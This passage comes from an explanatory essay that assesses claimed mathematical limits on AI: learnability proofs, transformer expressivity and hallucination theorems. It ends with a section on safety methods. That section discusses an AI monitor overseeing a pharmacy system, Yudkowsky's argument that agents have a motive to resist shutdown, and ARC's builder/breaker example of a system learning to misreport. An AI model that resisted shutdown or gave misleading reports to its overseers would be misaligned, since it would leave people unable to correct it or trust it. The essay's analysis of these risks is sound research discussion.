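Guerzhoy found a more basic problem. Van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean two different things. When they introduce Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D is the distribution given in the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learned human behaviour well might learn nothing from those samples, and then the four steps would give wrong answers. The reduction works only if M can learn from every such distribution.

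There is good reason to think no method can do that. Suppose each situation is a 128-bit number, and the behaviour is the first bit of its encryption under a secret key. A short, fast program containing the key predicts every answer. To a learner without the key, the answers look random, and if it could predict them from samples, it would have found a weakness in the cipher. So if the cipher is secure, some simple functions cannot be learned. Guerzhoy gives a similar example and notes that the general fact has been well known since Valiant's work in 1984. However, nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles the output of a cipher.

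Because the proof requires M to work on every distribution, it would also rule out the image classifiers of 2012, as Guerzhoy points out. They learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" throughout the proof, every step works as well as before.

Guerzhoy's simpler example is learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is certainly learnable, but the same substitution would "prove" that it isn't. A defender might say that nobody has really solved ImageNet, because image classifiers still make mistakes no person would make, but that objection doesn't apply to the brightness task. The proof uses no fact about people, photographs or brightness, so it can't be used to distinguish tasks that are hard to learn from easy ones.

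The mistake amounts to assuming that a particular problem is as hard as the worst case. Guerzhoy compares it to calling a particular satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability in general is NP-complete. That problem can be solved quickly if each of its conditions offers only two alternatives, instead of the three in 3-SAT.

Requiring Ingenia's method to work on every distribution also undermines the inference from Ingenia's task to the real one. Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty because they gave Ingenia perfect data and a low standard. But working on every distribution may be much harder than learning from people. Similarly, if pharmacy students with unlimited time and perfect notes all failed an exam that could cover any subject, that wouldn't show that the ordinary pharmacy exam was hard.

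### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy sees three barriers to repairing the proof. One is that somebody would have to define "human-like" mathematically. A reduction to the problem of learning human behaviour has to use facts about human behaviour, and nobody has an exact description of it. Human behaviour is also very structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people seldom answer a question with a random string of letters. This makes it hard to avoid the need for a definition by arguing that people are so varied that their behaviour is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy says that a proof that human behaviour was "almost" arbitrary in some interesting way would be highly interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues don't offer one.

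Another approach is to look for a part of human behaviour that cannot be learned. People can follow algorithms, including ciphers, so perhaps the data contain some cipher-like examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is limited. They use pen and paper, and if the data include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. The data might even include a computer program for the same algorithm.

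If the data leave out the written steps, the problem may be impossible for the uninteresting reason that the data lack the information needed to solve it. For example, nobody can predict messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key used only once, without seeing the pad. Some failures of this kind don't matter in practice. A hospital would not reject an AI pharmacist for being unable to guess a colleague's password. Anyone who repairs the proof by leaving out the steps therefore has to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters.

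The remaining barrier is inductive bias, a learner's preference for some patterns over others. Engineers choose a learner whose bias suits the task, so a repaired proof would have to deal with every learner they might choose. Guerzhoy points out that a good model exists for any given computable function. In the extreme case, a learner could ignore its data and print a program that already behaves like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that such a program exists. If one program covers situations of every length, then a fast "learner" for human behaviour also exists, although nobody knows how to write it. A proof about human behaviour alone would therefore have to show that *people* cannot find a suitable learner, which is a different kind of claim from the Ingenia theorem.

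Guerzhoy's critique leaves the question of whether learning from data can reach human ability as open as it was before the theorem. He does not claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, or that nobody could ever repair the proof. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable, and allows that people may never find the right inductive bias.

Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their conclusion. In June 2026 they published a review for psychologists. Its preprint, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, cites the theorem as showing that training AI systems up to human-level cognition is intractable. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij as saying that even with astronomical resources, technology companies "won't even be able to get close". The preprint doesn't cite Guerzhoy,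 whose critique came out in 2026 in the same journal as the original proof. Van Rooij's group does not seem to have published a direct reply.

The preprint allows that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on "well-circumscribed tasks", and labelling photographs is such a task. This concession doesn't answer the ImageNet objection, because nothing in the proof separates narrow tasks from general ones. The Perfect-vs-Chance problem requires only a yes or no for each input, which is about as narrow as a task can be.

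### No free lunch

A simpler argument against learning often starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that no learning method performs better than any other on average over all possible problems.

For example, three yes-or-no facts can combine in 8 ways, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules that answer yes or no to each combination. Suppose the data give the answers for five combinations. Then 2^3, or 8, rules fit the data, one for each way of answering the other three. For each of those three combinations, four of the rules answer "yes" and four answer "no".

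The same is true for inputs of any length. There are 2^n inputs of n bits, and if the data cover t of them, 2^(2^n − t) rules fit the data. Half of those rules give "yes" on any unseen input. If every rule is equally likely, even the best learner will be right on unseen inputs only half the time.

However, the rules that people want machines to learn are very different from rules picked at random from all possible rules. With twenty facts about each prescription, there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. Fewer than 2^1,001 of them can be described in 1,000 bits or fewer, so almost every rule is a huge table with no pattern. A real pharmacy's rules are much simpler. For example, if children's doses need a second check, they need it every day of the week. The theorem applies to human learners too, yet pharmacy students learn to handle prescriptions they have never seen. They can do this because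 the world has patterns and people tend to notice the kinds of patterns it has.

Engineers can build such a tendency into a machine. A convolutional neural network, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image. A detector for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 9 weights to learn. Without this restriction, a layer that connected every pixel of a 200-by-200 image to 40,000 outputs would have 1.6 billion. The restriction suits photographs because a cat's ear looks much the same in any corner of the picture. If someone shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the pixels would still contain the same information about the labels, but the network would lose its advantage.

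Whether a learner's bias suits a task therefore depends on the task and the world, which the no-free-lunch theorems leave out. Nobody knows in advance whether the biases of current language models suit everything that people do, so a sceptic can reasonably doubt it. But counting all possible rules can't settle the question, so the sceptic needs evidence about language models and people.

### Evolution and P ≠ NP

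Children learn to behave like people from a feasible number of examples, so human brains must have a suitable inductive bias. Evolution produced those brains by a physical process, so Guerzhoy would sooner doubt P ≠ NP than accept that producing creatures with language is intractable. He warns that anyone who assumes P ≠ NP in an argument about language models may be begging the question.

This is a fair warning, but P ≠ NP is probably not the mistake in the argument about Ingenia. The theorem uses a form of P ≠ NP to show that no fast learner can succeed on every distribution. Evolution never produced such a learner, since people can't learn to predict a good cipher from examples. The existence of people is therefore compatible with P ≠ NP and with the Ingenia theorem, but not with the further claim that no feasible process can produce human-like behaviour. Anyone who infers that claim from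 P ≠ NP needs to explain how evolution produced people. Evolution's vast resources are only part of an explanation, because each child still has to learn from a few years of experience.

### The argument from complex systems

Van Rooij and colleagues have a theorem that isn't specifically about people. The argument from Landgrebe and Smith (2022), *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, is about human brains from the start, but has no theorem. In simplified form, it runs:

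1. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore, nobody can build a machine as intelligent as a person.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Landgrebe and Smith mean that the conclusion will hold forever, and they think machines will not even reach the general intelligence of crows. They distinguish what is impossible with present technology from what would break a law of physics and from what mathematics rules out. They say they mainly use "impossible" in the mathematical sense, and give the halting problem as an example.

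Rapaport objects that they never give a proof like the one for the halting problem. The third premise has to cover every possible method, but most of their evidence is about known ones.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that modelling the brain would take a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists as good as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that such an advance would never come. They compare hoping for it to hoping that new laws of physics will permit a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine would break well-tested laws, and they cannot name a law that a new kind of mathematics would break. The opinions of Feynman and Heisenberg are some evidence, but they fall well short of proof. Many experts were just as confident about the Fourier transform before October 2026.

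Rapaport also notices that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. That would make the third premise true by definition but the fourth much harder to establish. To show that the brain is a complex system in this sense, they would first have to show that nobody can model it, which is what they set out to prove.

His analysis of the first premise depends on distinguishing simulation from emulation. He defines one system as simulating another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by any means, and as emulating it if it also goes through the same steps. Suppose a pharmacist remembers from training that two drugs are dangerous together, and a program finds the pair in a table. The program simulates this part of the pharmacist's work without emulating the pharmacist's brain.

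Rapaport argues that simulation is enough for many AI researchers, and that it doesn't have to be perfect, because people vary widely in intelligence and a machine only has to come within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith say they consider and reject ways of building such a machine without emulating human intelligence. Rapaport answers that they seem to equate intelligence with the brain, when one aim of AI research is to find out whether intelligence needs a brain.

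The second premise is doubtful too, if it means that engineers must be able to predict a system before they can build it. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that resist exact mathematical analysis include steam engines, which people have built. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first good theory of steam engines.

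Rapaport compares the argument to saying that a ladder is the only way to reach the Moon and that no ladder can be long enough. The comparison describes the weakness of the first premise well, but it makes the optimist's position look better than it was, because when Rapaport wrote in 2023, rockets had already reached the Moon and nobody had a design for a machine with human-level intelligence. His objections show that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved such a machine impossible, but the objections don't show how to build one.

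## Checking a limit claimed for language models

Van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove a limit on every method of learning. A limit on one design is much easier to prove, because theorists know exactly how the design works. They have proved several such limits for neural networks. These theorems are sound, but people go wrong when they apply one to a later design that lacks the feature the proof relied on.

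### Perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, tests whether a picture fits a pattern. Each of its detectors covers part of the picture and outputs 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, worked out what such machines cannot compute. The simplest case is the rule "exactly one of these two inputs is on". Suppose the machine has one detector for each input, with weights a and b, and answers yes when the total exceeds a threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t is at least 0. With only one input on, the answer must be yes, so a and b are each greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the machine wrongly answers yes when both inputs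 are on.

The proof requires that each detector receive only one input, because a detector that received both could apply the rule by itself. Minsky and Papert recognised that nothing interesting is true of all perceptrons, so they proved theorems about particular families. In one family, each detector covers only a small patch of the picture. They proved that no perceptron in this family can determine whether a figure is in one piece.

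Three long horizontal lines, one above another, show why. At each end, a short bar joins the middle line to either the top or bottom line. If both bars go up, the bottom line is disconnected from the other two, and if both go down, the top line is. If one goes up and the other down, all three lines are connected.

Suppose the perceptron classifies a figure as connected when its score is above 10, and the figure with both bars up scores 8. Moving either bar down alone connects the figure, so each move must raise the score by more than 2, say by 3. No detector covers both ends, so moving both bars down raises the score by 6, to 14, and the perceptron classifies a figure in two pieces as connected. Adding more detectors doesn't help if they all cover only small patches.

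A second layer solves the two-input problem. One unit in the first layer detects that at least one input is on, and another detects that both are. The final unit turns on if the first of these is active and the second is not. In 1969 researchers lacked a good way to train networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgment" was that extending perceptrons to several layers would be "sterile", and they called it an important research problem to explain or reject this judgment. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how changing each weight in any layer would change the error, and multilayer networks became trainable.

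O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, since Minsky and Papert labelled it as intuition and invited others to test it. Many readers lost the distinction between intuition and proof. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of an online course, contrasts what the book proved with what people believed, including that neural networks in general cannot compute the two-input rule. According to Lehigh University's *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, the book made neural networks an unpopular field for a time.

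Guerzhoy notes that people can also read the book as making a broader claim, that even multilayer networks could not tractably represent complicated functions at the sizes then available. Nobody had proved this, though it may have been a sensible guess about the computers of 1969. Unlike the theorem about the three lines, it could stop being true as computers improved.

### A transformer that answers in one pass

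Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists, using attention to bring in information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer question leads to more parallel computation for each new token, but not more sequential steps.

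Theorists compare this with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine some 0s and 1s into a new one. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that circuits of fixed depth can do whatever a transformer can do in one pass, if the transformer's numbers have limited precision. The number of gates in these circuits may grow as a fixed power of the input length, and some gates output whichever value most of their inputs have. Limited precision means that the number of binary digits is proportional to log n for an input of n tokens. For a million tokens, log n in base 2 is about 20.

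The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the depth of these circuits does not depend on the length of the input, so stacking a fixed number of layers still gives a circuit of fixed depth.

Suppose five medicine bottles stand in a row, and a list of swaps is applied to them in order, each exchanging two bottles. The task is to work out which bottle ends up first. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that circuits of fixed depth cannot do this for arbitrarily long lists. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even ruled out that such circuits can solve every problem in P. The theorem about transformers is proved, but most of the failures people derive from it depend on unproved assumptions.

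Merrill and Sabharwal limit their theorem to exact solutions on long enough inputs, so a transformer may easily solve short cases. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output. Chatbots do this when they write a reply one token at a time, reading everything written so far before choosing the next token.

### Writing out the steps

A model can solve the bottle problem by writing down the new order after every swap, because each step then needs only the last order and the next swap. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning like this became popular in 2022. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how companies trained models to do it automatically, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

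Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the extra steps add. The last row of this table comes from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Steps if n is 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what fixed-depth circuits can |
| About log n | 10 | Little more; probably not whether a driver can get from one place to another through one-way streets |
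| About n | 1,000 | Any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of five bottles |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | No limit | Whatever a Turing machine can |

The proof that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine gives a design for doing so. At each step the model writes down the machine's state, the symbol the machine puts on its tape, and the direction the head moves. The transformer has no tape, so it uses this record to find the symbol under the head. It adds up the earlier moves to get the head's current position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol written then.

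Some of these results assume an idealised form of attention and slightly altered layers. More importantly, they show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably infeasible in many cases. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses another way to add steps, in which a transformer runs the same layers repeatedly without producing text in between.

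Tools and external memory further extend what a language model can do. A model that can run code does not have to do a long calculation itself. To find the shortest round trip of 20 cities, for example, it can write a program that uses a standard method that takes about 420 million basic steps, which a laptop finishes in seconds. A model that can read and change files can work on more text than it can take in at once. Together, the model and its files can act like a Turing machine and its tape.

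No tool lets a model decide halting for every program or makes an intractable problem tractable. The model also has to choose a suitable tool, describe the problem correctly and notice when the result is wrong. How well it does these things depends on its ability and is not set by a theorem about circuits.

### A recent stretch

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models, and agents built on them, cannot correctly carry out tasks above a fairly low level of complexity. For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a model does about N²d operations. Sikka and Sikka conclude that it must fail at any task that requires more operations than that.

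But N²d is the amount of computation in a single pass. A model that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 passes, and it can make more for a harder task. One of the paper's examples is listing every possible string of a given length. That list may be too long for anyone to write, but the model also makes more passes when it writes a longer list.

Another example, matrix multiplication, fails even if we count only one pass. Two 100-by-100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 20,000 tokens. N² is then at least 400 million, while the standard method needs only a million multiplications.

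Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they don't believe reasoning models escape the limit. Their first reason is that each step still takes the same amount of computation, but Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that a sequence of such steps can do more than a single step. Sikka and Sikka's second reason is that a model's token budget is too small for many complex tasks. That is a fair point about tasks that need exponentially many steps, but no other computer can complete those tasks either.

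They also accept that several models working together can do more than a single model can. Landymore's headline, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, omits all of this.

### Do small errors ruin long tasks?

In talks in 2023, LeCun made a different argument, about accuracy. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking a reply off the path to a correct answer, the errors are independent, and the model can never recover. Then a reply of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. The same formula applies to the steps of a task, so with an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

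The arithmetic is right, but real mistakes are often recoverable. A programmer whose code won't run reads the error message and tries again, and a model can do the same. If a model corrects nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and it completes 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. Error rates also fall as models improve, which is one possible explanation for the growth in the time horizons METR measures.

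Engineers can reduce errors further by having three copies of the model do each step and taking the majority answer. If each copy has a 1% chance of error per step and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to 74%. With five copies, it is 99%.

Voting works much less well if the copies make the same mistakes, as copies of one model reading the same prompt often do. For example, they may all misread an ambiguous abbreviation in a doctor's note. If shared mistakes like this affect one step in 200, no number of votes can raise the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly above 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. Different models, reworded prompts or a check by an ordinary program may help, because they are less likely to fail in the same places.

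Meyerson and colleagues tested voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Each call to a small OpenAI model produced one move. They gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and sampled answers until one answer led by three votes. They discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

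A rough calculation shows that a small change in the model's accuracy can greatly change its chance of completing a long run. If 1% of votes are wrong and the wrong votes all agree, the wrong answer gets three votes ahead first with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 99³), or about one in a million. A run of a million moves would then succeed about a third of the time. If 0.2% of votes are wrong, it would succeed about 99% of the time.

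The experiment refutes the claim that errors must ruin every long task done by a language model. It also counters evidence that Sikka and Sikka cite, an Apple experiment in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the same puzzle. They failed partly because one model had to produce a long solution by itself. But the Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well, because the experimenters knew a strategy that always works, a short prompt could describe the whole situation, and each step had one right answer. Much of the work of running a hospital pharmacy has none of these advantages.

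### Is hallucination inevitable?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Xu and colleagues, whose 2024 theorem covers every "formal world", define it more broadly as any answer other than the correct one.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, the same trick as the program D in the proof about halting. Suppose a program can list all the models in some set, and all possible questions. Define the correct answer to question 1 as something model 1 does not say, the correct answer to question 2 as something neither model 1 nor model 2 says, and so on. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it. A program can work out these answers by running the models, so they count as a formal world, and every model on the list is wrong infinitely often in that world.

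The proof is valid, but the truth in that world depends on what the models say, unlike whether two drugs are dangerous together. The proof also works for any computable way of answering questions, including a search engine and, if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, a pharmacist. Even so, *Hallucination Mitigation using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (2025) cites the theorem as showing that nobody can eliminate hallucinations from language models.

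The theorem also sets no minimum error rate, as the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) suggests. A model could in principle correctly answer every question under 10,000 characters, which covers nearly everything people ask, and still get infinitely many longer ones wrong.

A model could also reply "I don't know" to everything. It would never say anything false, although by Xu's definition it would hallucinate every time. A more useful system could answer from a checked database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues gave an example like this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to show that hallucination is not inevitable.

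Kalai and colleagues also explained why models hallucinate so much anyway. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model that has only learned to imitate text to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give that answer zero points, the same as a wrong answer, and give a right answer one point. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

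Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty. To reward only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right, the test should deduct three points for a wrong answer. The 30% guess is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model does better to say "I don't know". The drawback is that it answers fewer questions. This is a good remedy for guessing, but it doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still lists hallucination as a limitation, and suggests detectors that would flag when a model's internal signs of confidence don't match what it writes.

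Theorists have also begun to study how often a system has to be wrong. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) uses a game in which an adversary secretly picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a known collection. In each round the adversary reveals one more string from the language, and the algorithm has to produce an unrevealed string from the same language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that if the languages in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an algorithm can always eventually stop making mistakes.

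Panigrahi and colleagues looked at collections too large to number in this way. For some of these, an algorithm has to keep making mistakes forever, but the mistakes can become increasingly rare. For example, an algorithm that erred only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make 20 mistakes in the first million rounds. For any error rate above zero, there is also a collection for which that is the lowest rate an algorithm can achieve. And for some collections, the adversary can stop an algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

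These results limit language models less than they seem to. Programs can be numbered, so the 2024 result applies to any collection in which each language has a program that recognises it, and the algorithm eventually stops making mistakes. But this may take longer than anyone can wait, and the algorithm can't detect when it has made its last mistake. The game is also easier than answering questions, because the algorithm may produce any correct string. That freedom is much like being allowed to abstain, so the result doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues.

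### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, claim a broader limit, that language models cannot generate valid scientific data beyond what they learned in training. They count a task as beyond the horizon if it requires going outside the range of the training data, needs causal reasoning that the model did not pick up from correlations in the data, or concerns information that appeared after training.

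They base this on eight constraints, which they present as consequences of how language models work. Only one is a theorem:

- *Some questions are undecidable.* This follows from the halting problem and applies to every computer. Kimuya and colleagues misstate it as meaning that some individual questions have no prompt that yields a correct answer, but a model could answer any single yes-or-no question correctly, if only by luck.
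- *A model can't plan ahead within a single pass.* Each token does depend only on earlier ones, but that doesn't rule out planning. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming verse, often picked the rhyme before it started the line.
- *A model has no model of the world.* This is a conjecture. Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it, and could change its moves by editing that representation. This is good evidence that such a model can arise from sequences alone, at least for a simple world.
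- *The context window is a hard bound.* The cost of standard attention does grow with the square of the length, but the bound is a fact about each model at a given time. Kimuya and colleagues give a typical maximum of 128,000 tokens, while Sikka and Sikka had already cited models with a million in 2025.
- *Training rewards plausible text, so hallucination is inevitable.* The description fits the first stage of training. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can learn to abstain.
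- *A model has no real understanding.* This is a philosophical claim, and no output could refute it.
- *A model doesn't know what it doesn't know.* Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could often estimate whether their answers were right, though less reliably on unfamiliar tasks.
- *A model can only interpolate within its training data.* This is the constraint on which the horizon depends most, and as a general claim about learning it is false.

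Kimuya and colleagues define the range of the training data as its convex hull. For points on a sheet of paper, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In the earlier example, prescriptions are described by twenty yes-or-no facts, so each combination of facts is a corner of a twenty-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube is inside the hull of the other corners, so every combination missing from the training data is outside the hull. Yet a learner with a suitable inductive bias can get all of these missing combinations right after about ten examples.

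The condition about time is also too strong. An eclipse in 2040 will produce data long after a model's training, but anyone with the laws of motion and a computer can predict when it will happen.

The horizon claim is also partly true by definition, because Kimuya and colleagues treat "beyond the horizon" as equivalent to "the model cannot reliably perform the task". They exempt systems that use a physics simulator because they no longer consider these pure language models. They also require anyone who says a future model has crossed the horizon to show that it has a changed architecture or some similar addition, not just better results. Under that rule, an ordinary language model could not refute the horizon claim by succeeding at a task. The new mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 would not necessarily refute it either, since some of those systems used proof checkers.

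The main experiment tested one model, GPT-5.2, on one electrical circuit. Kimuya and colleagues asked the model to write programs that would generate readings from a short circuit protected by diodes, once with only basic information and once with the full laboratory procedure. They then compared the generated readings with real measurements.

One of the paper's main findings is that the generated data fit Ohm's law too perfectly. The resistance differed from voltage divided by current by only about 5 × 10^-17 ohms, compared with about 6 × 10^-3 in the real data. But the model's program had calculated the resistance by dividing the voltage by the current, so only rounding error was left. Real readings would give the same result if someone calculated the resistance that way, so this test can't show whether the model understands circuits.

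Other failures are more informative. Even with the full procedure, the generated voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect, and they included far more extreme values than normal measurement noise would produce. This is evidence that GPT-5.2 simulated this circuit badly with these prompts. It is weak evidence about other models and no evidence of a limit that all language models share.

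Kimuya and colleagues also didn't ask a person to do the task. An engineer without the equipment would have to invent the noise in the readings too, and might get it wrong. Their advice not to treat generated data as measurements is sound, but it applies equally to data made up by an engineer.

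## Deciding who must prove what about a safety method

Claims about safety methods go wrong in much the same ways as claims about what AI systems can do. Suppose a hospital plans to let an AI system run its pharmacy while a second AI system, the monitor, reads every order and blocks the dangerous ones. People could make four claims about the monitor:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| It will keep patients safe. | A proof whose assumptions hold in the hospital, or strong evidence from conditions like those the monitor will face |
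| It might keep them safe. | One plausible, concrete story in which it works, with no step that anyone knows to be impossible |
| It might fail. | One plausible, concrete story in which it fails, such as both systems misreading the same abbreviation |
| It must fail. | An argument that covers every version of the monitor and every way of using it |

Both "might" claims are true of most untested methods. Someone who predicts that the monitor will fail doesn't need a proof, but does need much more than one story of how it could fail, because engineers who hear about the abbreviation can change the monitor.

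### From "I can't show that it works" to "it will fail"

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "impossible" can mean either that someone has proved a thing can't be done or only that the speaker can't see a way to do it. The difference is worth watching for in Yudkowsky's own writing about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want).

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives more than forty reasons to expect that the first very powerful AI system will kill everyone. He would accept a useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for a proof of safety. He also writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle", and thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He instead predicts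 that researchers will not find the answers in time, given that they can't retry after a fatal mistake.

Some of the items go further, including one on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system or shut it down. Yudkowsky reports that researchers at his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for a mathematical description of an agent that accepts being switched off and didn't find one, and he calls this approach "lethally unworkable". His other reason is that an agent with almost any goal has a motive to avoid being shut down, because it can't fetch coffee, for example, once it is off. He compares training it to accept shutdown with training a system that understands arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The training might work on questions like the ones it covered and fail on others. This is a good reason to expect difficulty,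 but it doesn't cover every way of building such an agent.

Paul Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before joining the Alignment Research Center (ARC; Filan, 2021). In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) replied that MIRI's failure is "not much evidence" against corrigibility, because society has put very little effort into the problem and he thinks MIRI would also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

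Christiano also objects that Yudkowsky attacks particular versions of a research idea and then gives up on the idea. Future researchers can choose the details, so a prediction that the idea will fail has to allow for versions nobody has proposed yet. Yudkowsky makes this allowance for a hostile AI system, which he expects to find strategies people haven't thought of, but Christiano complains that he doesn't make a similar allowance for people. The objection is fair, though the allowances needn't be equal, since a superintelligence would presumably be better than people at finding strategies.

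The same question arises over what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a use of powerful AI that stops everyone else from building a dangerous system. Nobody has named an act that would achieve this using only an AI system too weak to be dangerous, and he concludes that none exists. He argues that stopping every other project takes a great deal of power, so a system that could do it would not be safe merely by being weak. That may be right about single acts, but Christiano answers that no single decisive act is needed, because safe AI systems could lower the risk gradually by speeding up safety research and demonstrating the danger convincingly.

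A commenter on Christiano's post accuses Yudkowsky of moving between "this approach doesn't obviously solve the problem" and "this approach is doomed". Readers can make the same shift. In his outline of the list, *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that most safety ideas are "known to be useless" and, in the next line, that there is "no plan for how to do anything useful". Showing that the ideas are useless requires an argument against each one, whereas a plan could be missing simply because nobody has worked one out.

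Christiano thinks that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control from people, and that no current alignment plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of changes. So he and Yudkowsky agree that nobody can show that a method will work, but they disagree about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems first. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of treating "the first critical try has to succeed" as if it meant "nobody can learn anything from earlier tries". This is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky says that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems. But he also argues at length that much of it won't carry over, and Christiano finds those arguments too loose to support so much confidence.

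People can just as easily make the opposite mistake of concluding that a safety method will work because nobody has shown that it will fail. Yudkowsky complains about people who stay cheerful because there is no proof that things won't go well. He is right that the lack of such proof is no reason for confidence.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC has a way of examining a safety method on paper before anyone can test it, as exploratory engineering does with designs. In a December 2021 report, it described its research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes an algorithm for making an AI system safe, and the breaker has to describe a concrete and plausible case in which the algorithm fails. The builder then changes the proposal or argues that the case isn't plausible, and the game continues until one of them runs out of ideas.

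Three of the difficulties Christiano lists in his reply to Yudkowsky can serve as an example. He says ARC's report discusses all three. Suppose an AI system watches a hospital's morphine safe through cameras, and the hospital wants it to answer honestly when asked whether the morphine is still there.

The builder suggests training the system on the staff's answers. The breaker points out that the staff sometimes make mistakes. If a thief holds a photograph of the full safe in front of the camera, the staff will say the morphine is still there. The system may learn to predict what the staff would say, including their mistakes, instead of learning to report where the morphine is.

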